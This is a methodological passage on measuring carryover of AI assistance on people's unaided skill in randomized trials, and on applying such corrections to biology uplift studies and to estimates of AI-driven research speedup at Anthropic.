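Researchers must measure carryover before they can correct a trial's result for it. Even in a person-randomized trial, the main result alone doesn't show how AI use affected people's unaided skill. Five additions to a trial provide the necessary data.

### What to add to a trial

| Addition | What it measures | Effect it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
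| Unaided baseline before anyone uses the AI | Y(0,0) at the start | First-use effect, with the first AI-assisted results |
| Never-exposed group, measured throughout | Y(0,0) at each later date | Adoption effect, with regular users' AI-assisted results |
| Unaided test at the end for everyone | Y(0,h) | Same-period difference, with AI-assisted results from the same time |
| Delayed repeat of the unaided test | Y(0,h) after a spell without the AI | How the same-period difference would change after the AI was withdrawn |
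| Log of each person's AI use | h | All three, by showing how much exposure each result describes |

The **baseline** has to be measured before random assignment, because people who know their group may try more or less hard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording earlier AI use at this point too. For people who have already used the AI, the baseline does not measure Y(0,0).

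The **never-exposed group** shows how much people would have changed without AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had no such group, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) included one. Its 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order, first unaided, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then unaided again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly assigned a small or large deduction.

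Between the first and last phases, correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. A before-and-after comparison of the low-price group alone would have shown its improvement but not that it gained 0.63 less than the group without AI. The published test statistic implies an interval for this difference from about 1.6 lower to 0.3 higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

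The **end test** should be as difficult as the baseline but use different tasks. Trattner recommends rotating the sets of tasks, so that some participants' baseline tasks are other participants' end test. Otherwise, high scores on an easy end test could be mistaken for learning. Losing the AI can also distract participants. In their repeated fractions trial, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the pretest problems, which participants had already seen. They removed it before the final problems so that both groups saw their screen change at the same moment. Where withholding the AI could harm someone, as in medicine, Trattner suggests testing people on simulations or past cases.

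A few unaided tasks at the end of an AI session are not enough to estimate the same-period difference. Trattner describes a study in which participants judged four health claims with AI and then four without it. With one version of the assistant, they were right 88.6% of the time with AI and 69.2% without it. Because the unaided claims always came last, the gap of 19.4 percentage points also includes any effects of fatigue, practice or carryover. Randomly choosing which claims came with AI would have separated the effect of AI from those of fatigue and practice.

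A **delayed repeat** shows whether a change in skill lasts. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants kept some of their gains when they answered follow-up questions immediately after losing access to the AI. The paper does not call this learning, partly because an immediate test can't show whether a skill will last. A loss can also appear much later. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test after 45 days.

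Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use regularly at work. As with a washout, researchers should record any AI use during the delay. People may also learn something from the first test that improves their performance on the second. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the first test to a random half of each group.

The log should cover use both inside and outside the trial, and distinguish requests for explanations from requests for finished answers. Participants' own accounts are not a reliable substitute. Wu and colleagues excluded 8 of their 150 recruits because their self-reported AI use did not match the computer's records.

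### The correction

Suppose regular users in the running example score 60 unaided at the baseline and 55 at the end, while the never-exposed group rises from 60 to 61 through ordinary practice. The effect of AI use on unaided skill is the difference between these changes:

(55 − 60) − (61 − 60) = −6

The regular users score 74 with the AI at the end, so the same-period difference is 74 − 55 = 19. Adding the change in unaided skill gives the adoption effect:

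19 + (−6) = 13

The result is 74 − 61 = 13 points, the difference between regular users working with the AI and never-exposed people working without it. Without the never-exposed group, the researchers would have missed the one point that people gain from practice and estimated a skill loss of 5 points and an adoption effect of 14.

The same method works if people learn from the AI. If regular users' unaided score had risen from 60 to 66, the change in skill would be (66 − 60) − 1 = +5 and the same-period difference would be 8. The adoption effect would again be 8 + 5 = 13.

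This calculation is reliable only if the researchers chose the never-exposed group at random. If its members avoided the AI by choice, subtracting their baseline removes a constant difference in skill, but not a difference in how fast they would have improved.

### How uncertain the corrected estimate is

The correction has its own random error. If its error is independent of the error in the same-period difference, the standard error of the sum is

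√(SE of the difference² + SE of the correction²)

This example uses the same values as the earlier discussion of choosing a design, a standard deviation of 20 points on single tasks and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person. If 40 regular users each do 15 tasks, half with AI, the same-period difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. If they and 40 never-exposed people also do 10 unaided tasks at baseline and 10 at the end, the estimated change in skill has a standard error of 1.8 points. Combining the two estimates gives a standard error of 2.3 points.

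| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same-period difference | 19 | 16.1 to 21.9 |
| Change in unaided skill | −6 | −9.5 to −2.5 |
| Adoption effect | 13 | 8.5 to 17.5 |

The corrected interval is wider, but the narrower interval around 19 does not even contain 13.

Researchers with their own never-exposed group can get a more precise estimate by comparing that group directly with the regular users. The correction subtracts the regular users' unaided scores during the trial and then adds back their unaided scores on the end test. The two sets of scores cancel on average, but their random errors remain. Subtracting the never-exposed group's improvement from the regular users' improvement (from unaided baseline to AI-assisted work) avoids both errors. The estimate is still 13, but the margin of error falls from 4.5 points to 3.7. These figures assume that AI use changes everyone's skill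 by the same amount, and the margins would be larger if some people lost much more than others.

The correction is most useful when the never-exposed group comes from a different study. The formula still applies, but the interval does not account for the possibility that the other study's participants, tasks or exposure were too different to be comparable.

### Regression on earlier AI use

A task-randomized trial without a never-exposed group contains some information about carryover, because people build up exposure at different rates. Researchers can fit an equation to the unaided results:

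unaided score = person's usual level + b × (earlier AI-assisted tasks) + c × (task number) + error

The coefficient b estimates how much each earlier AI-assisted task changes scores on later unaided work. The coefficient c estimates the effect of ordinary practice or fatigue. For example, if b is −0.5, ten AI-assisted tasks lower later unaided scores by 5 points.

This works only if exposure varies among people who have done the same number of tasks. If everyone uses the AI on even-numbered tasks, as the Wisconsin judge did, the task number determines the exposure and the regression cannot separate b from c. Assigning the AI by coin toss solves this problem, because by their eleventh task some people will have used it three times and others seven.

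However, chance creates only small differences in how many earlier tasks people did with AI, which makes the carryover estimate imprecise. In the example with 40 people and 15 tasks each, the estimated effect of seven or eight earlier AI-assisted tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Researchers can create larger differences by randomly assigning some people to use AI on 20% of tasks and others on 80%. After 50 tasks, the two groups would differ by about 30 AI-assisted tasks.

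If participants decide how much to use the AI, the regression can show carryover where none exists. Suppose weaker participants normally score 50 and use the AI 40 times, while stronger ones score 70 and use it 10 times. The regression would estimate a loss of two-thirds of a point per use, even if using the AI had changed nobody's skill. Adjusting for a baseline score helps, but people with the same score may still differ in motivation or learning speed. Trattner therefore warns that adjusting for a person's history of AI use is no substitute for randomization.

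Wu and colleagues' data allow two comparisons, one based on participants' own choices and one based on random assignment. In the first, participants who asked the AI for help later placed 3.42 objects per minute unaided, while those who never asked placed 3.86. But those who never asked included people who could have asked and chose not to, perhaps because they found the puzzles easy.

The random prices allow a fairer comparison. People made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high one, and the low-price group's speed rose by 0.34 objects per minute less than the high-price group's. Dividing 0.34 by the gap of 3.34 requests suggests that each request reduced the gain by about 0.1 objects per minute. The method is sound if the price affected learning only through the number of requests. But the gap in requests could itself be due to chance, so this estimate is very uncertain.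 Researchers using this method need prices, or other encouragement, that change AI use substantially.

### Why a carryover test should not choose the analysis

The standard way to deal with carryover in crossover trials was once the two-stage procedure, which Grizzle proposed in 1965. Researchers first add up each person's results from both periods and test whether the average totals differ between the two orders of conditions. Everyone has worked in both conditions, so the averages should be the same unless carryover has changed one of them. The researchers analyse both periods unless the averages differ significantly, in which case they discard the second period and compare the groups in the first, before any carryover from the trial could occur.

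In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that this procedure makes the results less reliable. The totals can also differ without any carryover, because one group happens to contain more capable people. For example, the AI might add 10 points, but the people who start with it might by chance be 6 points better than the others.

| Order | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 76 with AI | 66 unaided | 142 |
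| Unaided first | 60 unaided | 70 with AI | 130 |

Within each group, the AI adds 10 points, so the ordinary crossover analysis gives the right answer. But the totals differ by 12, which in the example with 40 people would be significant at the 10% level researchers usually chose for this test. They would then discard the second period and report an effect of 76 − 60 = 16 points. That estimate is 6 points too high because it includes the imbalance between the groups, which the crossover analysis removes.

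In *Testing Times*, Senn (2020) simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover, to measure how often the two-stage procedure gives false positives. A sound analysis at the 5% level should give about 50. The ordinary crossover analysis gave 50 and the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then gave a false positive.

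Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the procedure, as Senn complains in *Viewpoint*, a note published more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* (2018) applied it separately to each outcome. The researchers analyzed only first-period data for a calculation test, where they had found significant carryover, and data from both periods for two other tests, where they had not.

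A significant result on a carryover test therefore has several possible explanations. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, the reporting standard for crossover trials, add another: the treatment may work better in one period than the other, which a two-period trial cannot distinguish from carryover. They ask researchers to explain why they expect carryover to be negligible, and do not recommend testing for it.

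### What a non-significant test shows

When a carryover test is non-significant, the data may be as compatible with a large carryover as with none, because the test compares different people and so has a large random error. In the example with 40 people, the estimated carryover has a standard error of 6.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the AI's effect. If people learned 6 points from the AI, biasing the trial by 3 points, the test would detect this only about a quarter of the time, even at the 10% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 280 people.

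*Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* (2023) found that researchers in four of 36 trials had tested for carryover and obtained a non-significant result. According to the review, such tests often have low power.

Trattner recommends an equivalence test to support a claim that carryover is negligible. The researchers decide in advance how much carryover would be too small to matter, perhaps 5 points in either direction, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. With 40 people, the interval would extend more than 10 points on each side of the estimate, so it could never fit. The trial would need about 180 people for the interval to fit, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

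The health-claims study shows how hard it is to measure carryover. Of its 552 participants, 474 returned after about eight days to judge new claims without AI answers. The difference between people who had used one version of the AI assistant and those who had used another was not significant, but Trattner could not rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

A carryover test is most informative when reported as an estimate with a confidence interval, because the interval shows which amounts of carryover the data exclude. "No significant carryover (p = 0.4)" could describe a precise trial or one too imprecise to detect even large carryover.

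### How much carryover would overturn a published result

Many published trials report no baseline, end test or never-exposed group. Readers can still calculate how large carryover would have to be to change the conclusion, and judge whether that much is plausible. Let C be the change in unaided skill caused by earlier AI use, negative for a loss, and let f be the share of unaided results that come from people who had already used the AI. Then:

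corrected effect = reported effect + f × C

In a task-randomized trial among regular users, f is 1 and the corrected figure is the adoption effect. In a crossover trial among newcomers, f is one half and the corrected figure is the first-use effect, if unaided work leaves no carryover of its own. The table applies the formula to a trial reporting a benefit of 8 points, with an interval from 3 to 13.

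| Conclusion | Skill loss needed, task-randomized trial | Skill loss needed, crossover trial |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is no longer statistically significant | 3 points | 6 points |
| The estimated benefit is zero | 8 | 16 |
| The AI does significant harm | More than 13 | More than 26 |

The colonoscopy evidence suggested a loss of 0 to 6 points for experienced endoscopists. If this were a task-randomized colonoscopy trial, skill loss could make the benefit non-significant but probably could not eliminate it. With both chance and this range of carryover included, the interval runs from 3 − 6 = −3 to 13 + 0 = 13, which includes zero. In a short session of office or school work, carryover of 10 points in either direction is plausible, so skill loss could reverse the sign of the estimate in a task-randomized trial but not in a crossover.

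In the health-claims study, f is also 1 because people always worked with the AI first. To explain the whole gap, carryover would have had to lower unaided accuracy by 19.4 points, more than in any of the education experiments. The assistant in this study always gave the right answer, so it is reasonable to conclude that it helped, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. If carryover changed unaided accuracy by up to 10 points in either direction, the benefit would be between about 9 and 29 points, before allowing for fatigue or chance.

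Learning from the AI requires the opposite check, because it can improve performance on the control tasks and make the measured benefit too small. If a task-randomized trial finds a benefit of 2 points and an organization needs 5 to justify the cost, learning that raised control performance by 3 points could account for the whole shortfall. A small or null result therefore needs a sensitivity analysis as much as a large one does.

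The corrected estimate depends on the range of carryover the reader is willing to consider. Senn (2012), in *The nuisance parameter nuisance*, calculated confidence intervals for one trial under different assumptions. The assumption about carryover made an enormous difference to the intervals, while the assumption about the shape of the data's distribution made hardly any. Without a limit on carryover, the effect could be any size, so researchers should choose a range before they see the results and support it with evidence from similar tasks and people.

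### What a trial should report

Readers can do these calculations only if the researchers publish basic facts about who used the AI and when. Existing standards cover some of them. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT standard for trials of medical AI, added 14 items on matters such as the software version, the expertise users need and how the AI's output affected decisions. None covers how much participants had used the AI before or whether the same people worked in both conditions. The 2026 guidelines for AI evaluation trials do better, but none of their 33 items requires an unaided end test or a report of the length of any gap between conditions.

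| What to report | Do existing standards ask for it? |
|---|---|
| **Prior AI use:** how much each group had used this tool and similar ones before the trial | Yes, the 2026 guidelines |
| **People in both conditions:** how many there were, and how many unaided tasks they did after using the AI | Only in part: the crossover standard asks researchers to describe the design |
| **Order:** which condition came first for each person, or how the researchers assigned tasks | For crossovers; the 2026 guidelines also suggest checking for effects of task order |
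| **Gaps:** the time between conditions, and any AI use during it | The crossover standard asks for the length of the washout |
| **Unaided trends:** unaided results over time and by amount of earlier AI use, with any end test | In part: the 2026 guidelines list skill loss among the harms to report, but do not say how to measure it |
| **Violations:** how many control participants used AI, how the researchers found out, and which tasks or people are missing | Yes, the 2026 guidelines |

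The second row matters most for the sensitivity analysis because it gives the value of f. If a paper says only that researchers randomized 1,000 patients, a reader can't tell whether the control patients' doctors had never used the AI or had used it that morning. Without one more sentence about those doctors, the reader would have to repeat the calculation with f at 0 and at 1, and the two answers could support opposite decisions.

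## Designing and reading uplift studies for safety decisions

AI developers use uplift studies to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A developer may want to know, for example, whether people with no laboratory training could do dangerous biological work with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials, and that this contributed to a stricter safety classification for its model Claude Opus 4.

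Developers could once rely more on benchmarks because, as METR explains in a post on the lessons of one biology trial, a model that scored worse than experts on biology tests was unlikely to pose a serious risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer use the scores to conclude that serious risk is unlikely, and trials with human participants matter more.

Such trials are slow. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the trial METR describes took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during that time. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model, so a release decision would often depend on a trial of an older model.

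### Which errors do the most harm

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to a model if it raises the share of novices who complete a task by at least 10 percentage points. The true effect is 12 points, but the unaided participants have learned from the AI, which raises their success rate by 4 points. The trial shows an effect of 8 points, so the developer releases the model without safeguards even though its true effect is above the threshold. Now suppose the true effect is 8 points, but skill loss has lowered the unaided success rate by 4 points. The trial shows an effect of 12 points, so the developer adds safeguards to a model whose true effect is below the threshold.

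Clearing a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than restricting a safe one, though safeguards do sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. A developer who wants to clear a model should therefore use the upper bound of the confidence interval for uplift, and raise it to allow for errors that hide uplift: learning from the AI, forbidden AI use by controls, spillover, and participants who use the AI badly. A developer or regulator who wants to justify a restriction should use the lower bound, and lower it to allow for skill loss and discouraged controls, which can exaggerate uplift. If the limit on acceptable uplift falls between the two adjusted bounds, the trial has not settled the question.

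An inconclusive result can still justify preparation. METR distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when it must have them working reliably. Safeguards can take months to build, so starting work on them should require weaker evidence than deploying them.

### A trial with separate groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial tested their capabilities rather than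 the help available to the public.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change a result based on so few successes.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The trial's interval for the difference excludes the predicted 15 points, but its interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the predicted 2.25. If the concern is how many people in a large population could succeed, the ratio matters more, and the trial does not rule out a doubling.

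The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers afterwards fitted a model to all five tasks combined and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

Hong and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition, which rules out carryover from permitted AI use during the trial. Before assigning the groups, they gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. The training used no examples from the study, and giving it to both groups kept any general benefit out of the comparison.

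The study strictly controlled access to AI. Participants worked on the researchers' laptops and phones, and the researchers blocked AI sites, AI answers in search engines, email and messaging. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, 65 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the conclusions.

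Forbidden AI use in the control group could not have hidden a large effect. Even if the seven who gave no answer had also used AI, 14% of the control group would have used it, compared with 97% of the AI group. Dividing by the difference between these rates, as in the correction for contamination of access, raises the top of the interval only from 6.9 to 8.3 points. But the survey question covered only people's own AI use, not tips from friends in the other group.

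Discouragement in the control group also seems unlikely to have mattered much. Sixty-four people in each group attended at least 35 sessions, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. However, control participants became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them, while those with AI access became less convinced of its help.

Poor use of the AI is a more likely reason for an underestimate. Some participants hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image, though images could have helped them diagnose problems. METR suggests that many people may be slow to learn to use these models well, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. Heavier users in the trial did not do significantly better on the one task where the researchers checked, but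 this is weak evidence about the effect of better training because participants chose how much to use the AI.

### A trial in which some people alternated

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on written and coding problems in biology rather than laboratory work. Ten people without a science background did written tasks over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The published allocation implies that each person did about 40 tasks, half of them with AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, usually did a single coding task, either with AI or without it.

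Across all the problems, AI raised estimated accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

Carryover could have distorted the results of the ten people who alternated. By the end they had used AI on about 20 tasks, far more than participants in most of the education experiments, and later tasks often covered related subjects. They also alternated on a fixed schedule rather than at random, so, as with the Wisconsin judge, no regression could distinguish between what they learned from the AI and what they gained from ordinary practice.

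The low unaided scores limit how much carryover could matter. On a test of practical virology knowledge, people scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, a difference of 22.6 points. Even if they had learned everything they got right unaided from the AI, learning could have hidden only 5.1 points of the benefit. Skill loss could explain the whole difference only if it had lowered the unaided score from 27.7% to 5.1%. The largest losses in the education experiments were about 13 points, and a loss of that size here would still leave a benefit of almost 10 points.

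People who did only one task provide a check on carryover, because no earlier task in the trial could have affected their scores. On one coding task, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without it, though only about 15 people did the task. On a longer virology problem, the groups' scores were similar, at 53% with AI and 58% without.

Access controls were weaker than in the laboratory trial. The study forbade control participants from using AI and told them to use a search setting without AI answers. It also provided an AI platform that logged what people did on it, but Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that participants used other AI tools. They argue that most of those doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were in-person staff on hourly pay without bonuses. That pay also gave people little reason to keep working on a hard problem without help, which could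 have made the benefit of AI look larger.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI use | Measured, but the level is not reported | Some participants had experience of evaluating models and writing prompts |
| AI training before assignment | Four hours for everyone | None described |
| Recorded violations | Four of 76 controls admitted AI use; seven gave no answer | No count of forbidden AI use; a few people found test questions online |
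| Final test with both groups unaided | None | None |
| Distortions the design excludes | Carryover from permitted AI use during the trial | The same, but only for people who did one task |
| Distortions still possible | Effects of earlier AI use; tips shared outside sessions; poor use of the AI | Carryover among the ten who alternated; hidden AI use; low effort by controls |

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory controlled access even more closely. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) kept ten employees apart and watched them attempt a three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. Observation makes secret AI use or sharing during the sessions very unlikely. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this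 large in favour of the AI group would occur about a quarter of the time.

Experts in the pilot also helped anyone who was stuck, which introduced a distortion that the larger trials avoided. If control participants got stuck more often, they received more help, and the benefit of AI would look smaller. The results after a second attempt are unclear because one more control participant succeeded, which would make two out of five, but the paper's total is three. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using such studies to observe how AI helps or misleads people, rather than to test for a statistically significant effect. These observations could help developers design safeguards, but they would not show whether a model exceeds a numerical limit.

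### What the control group should have

Both larger trials took AI away from control participants, including AI answers in search results. Most of Hong's participants were undergraduates in 2025, and many had probably used chatbots for years. A trial with such controls estimates the effect of taking AI away from people who are used to it, not the difference between them and people who have never had it. These controls may know more because of past AI use, or they may be out of practice at searching and reading for themselves.

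Hong and colleagues' data contain a weak hint of the first possibility. On one task, participants with more AI experience tended to succeed more often in the control group but less often in the AI group. If this pattern were real, earlier learning from AI would be shrinking the measured benefit. But both trends and the difference between them could be due to chance, and people who use AI a lot may differ in other ways.

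For a decision about the next model, control participants who have already used AI may be the right comparison, because potential attackers have used it too and withholding one more model would not change that. Choosing which tools to give the control group is harder. The table uses invented success rates for a task that 26% of people can complete with a new model.

| Control group's tools | Their success rate | Measured effect of the new model | Decision it informs |
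|---|---|---|---|
| Books and websites from before chatbots | 10% | 16 points | How much AI as a whole has raised the risk |
| Current search, with AI answers | 14% | 12 points | How much the model adds for people who do not use chatbots |
| The best earlier model | 20% | 6 points | How much this release adds to what is already available |

With a limit of 10 points, the new model would fail two of these comparisons and pass the third. The third is the most relevant to a single release if attackers could use the earlier model instead. They certainly could if anyone can download the earlier model, since its developer cannot recall it, but this is less certain if the developer could withdraw it or add safeguards.

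If a developer uses only the third comparison, five releases in a row could each add 6 points and pass, while together raising the success rate by 30 points. The developer could avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

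The other resources participants receive can also affect a study's result. On the virology problem where AI made no apparent difference, all participants had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI might have helped most. An attacker would have to find that paper, so giving it to the control group could have made the AI look less dangerous than it is.

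### Skill that outlasts access

Someone who learns a dangerous skill from an AI keeps it even if the developer closes their account or tightens the safeguards so that the model refuses further questions. The person could also stop using the AI before doing anything suspicious, so monitoring conversations would miss the later stages.

This weakens METR's argument for running trials only every few months. METR reasons that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. METR limits the argument to releases that a company can reverse, but reversing a release only reverses access to the model. If people learn quickly and remember what they learned, some of the added risk will remain.

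Some trials understate an AI's effect because they leave out the skill that users retain from it. Suppose 10% of people who have never used an AI can complete a task, 30% can do so with the AI, and 22% of regular users can still do so after losing access. A task-randomized trial among regular users would show an effect of 30 − 22 = 8 points. The adoption effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, of which 12 would remain after users lost access. With a limit of 10 points, the model would pass only because the trial leaves out the skill users learned from the AI.

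People who use AI can also end up less skilled than if they had practiced without it, as happened to the programmers who learned Trio with a chatbot. Attackers who depended on AI in this way would be easier to stop by cutting off their access. Measuring how much AI use raises or lowers the skill people retain without it therefore helps to show how much protection a developer gets from banning users.

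A trial like Hong's could measure retained skill by adding an unaided test at the end, on a new and equally harmless task, and repeating it several weeks later. The difference between the groups would estimate the skill retained after eight weeks of work with AI, relative to eight weeks with only the internet.

With 76 people in each group and a success rate of about 60%, a pass-or-fail result would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise. Scoring how far each person got would use the data better. Hong and colleagues tracked progress this way in the main trial, where more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps.

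Asking participants what they learned would be cheaper than testing them but much less reliable. After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked people whether they had been learning the biology or just finding answers. One person using AI for a coding problem said their understanding had progressed significantly, while another, on a test about pathogens, said they had mostly been finding answers. Such answers cannot replace a test, because people can misjudge how much they have learned, as the Turkish students did.

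### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some safety policies depend on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, which is a different kind of uplift. Faster development could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

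Small errors matter when an estimate is close to such a threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

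METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's own earlier trend, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. The study did not compare researchers who had AI with researchers who lacked it. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

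This comparison never requires anyone to work unaided, so skill loss cannot make a control group look slow. It also captures the combined effect of everyone in the company using AI, including the help they give each other. But the result depends heavily on how analysts draw the earlier trend. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

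The trend shows faster progress but not its cause. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR based its assessment on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot check the 80% estimate.

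Even if that figure is right, it does not give the speedup relative to having no AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period. But researchers were already using AI then, and if it made them 15% faster, the speedup relative to no AI would be 1.8 × 1.15, or about 2.1. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether the result exceeds a threshold of 2.

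**Randomized withdrawal** would compare the same company's researchers with and without AI at the same time. Of these methods, only this one uses random assignment to rule out better hardware or new staff as the cause of a difference. But METR's developer trials show that people refuse to take part or hold back tasks, and a company is unlikely to take AI away from half its researchers for months. Those working unaided would still use tools and code that colleagues had made with AI, which would shrink the measured effect. Carryover from past AI use could also change how fast people work unaided. For example, a withdrawal trial might find that AI made regular users 1.97 times as fast. The adoption effect would then be a factor of 1.8 if past AI use had made unaided work take 10% longer, and 2.2 if it had made unaided work take 10% less time.

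**Fixed tasks** prevent people from holding back the work that AI does best, and researchers can give them to people outside the company who have used AI less. But a task with a clear specification and answer leaves out much of research, such as deciding what to study. Lorica raises the same concern about the benchmarks behind METR's estimate.

Surveys are quick, but they ask people to imagine working without AI. Some respondents may picture losing it tomorrow and others may picture never having had it, so their answers may measure different effects. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made their work a median of 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of both figures. In an earlier review of Anthropic's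 February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the wording, and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately.

**Output trends** come from records instead of memory. Kwa (2026), of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Standard economic models imply from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. The speedup would be smaller if AI writes more verbose code, or if researchers now write programs for experiments that were hardly worth running. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

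| Method | What it compares | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized withdrawal | Regular users with and without AI | Too low from refusals, learning and spillover; too high from skill loss |
| Fixed tasks | Set problems with and without AI | Too high if AI helps less with open-ended research; the same carryover as above |
| Surveys | Actual work with imagined unaided work | Unclear which effect people report; often too high |
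| Output trends | One period with an earlier one | Too high if other causes contribute; too low if the earlier period already included AI |

A company could avoid some of these problems by randomizing its teams' access to each new model. Half the teams would get the model immediately, and the others would keep using the previous one for another month. Nobody would have to work without AI, so few people would have a reason to refuse. The trial would measure how much the new model adds over the old one, which is the comparison most relevant to an upcoming decision about the new model.

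Multiplying the results for successive models would give a rough total speedup, but the errors would accumulate. If each of four comparisons had an independent margin of error of 10%, the margin for the total would be about 20%. A month may also be too short to detect effects on longer research projects, and teams with the new model could share its output with the other teams. Both problems would make the speedup look too small, so the true speedup could be over a threshold even if the measured total were just below it.
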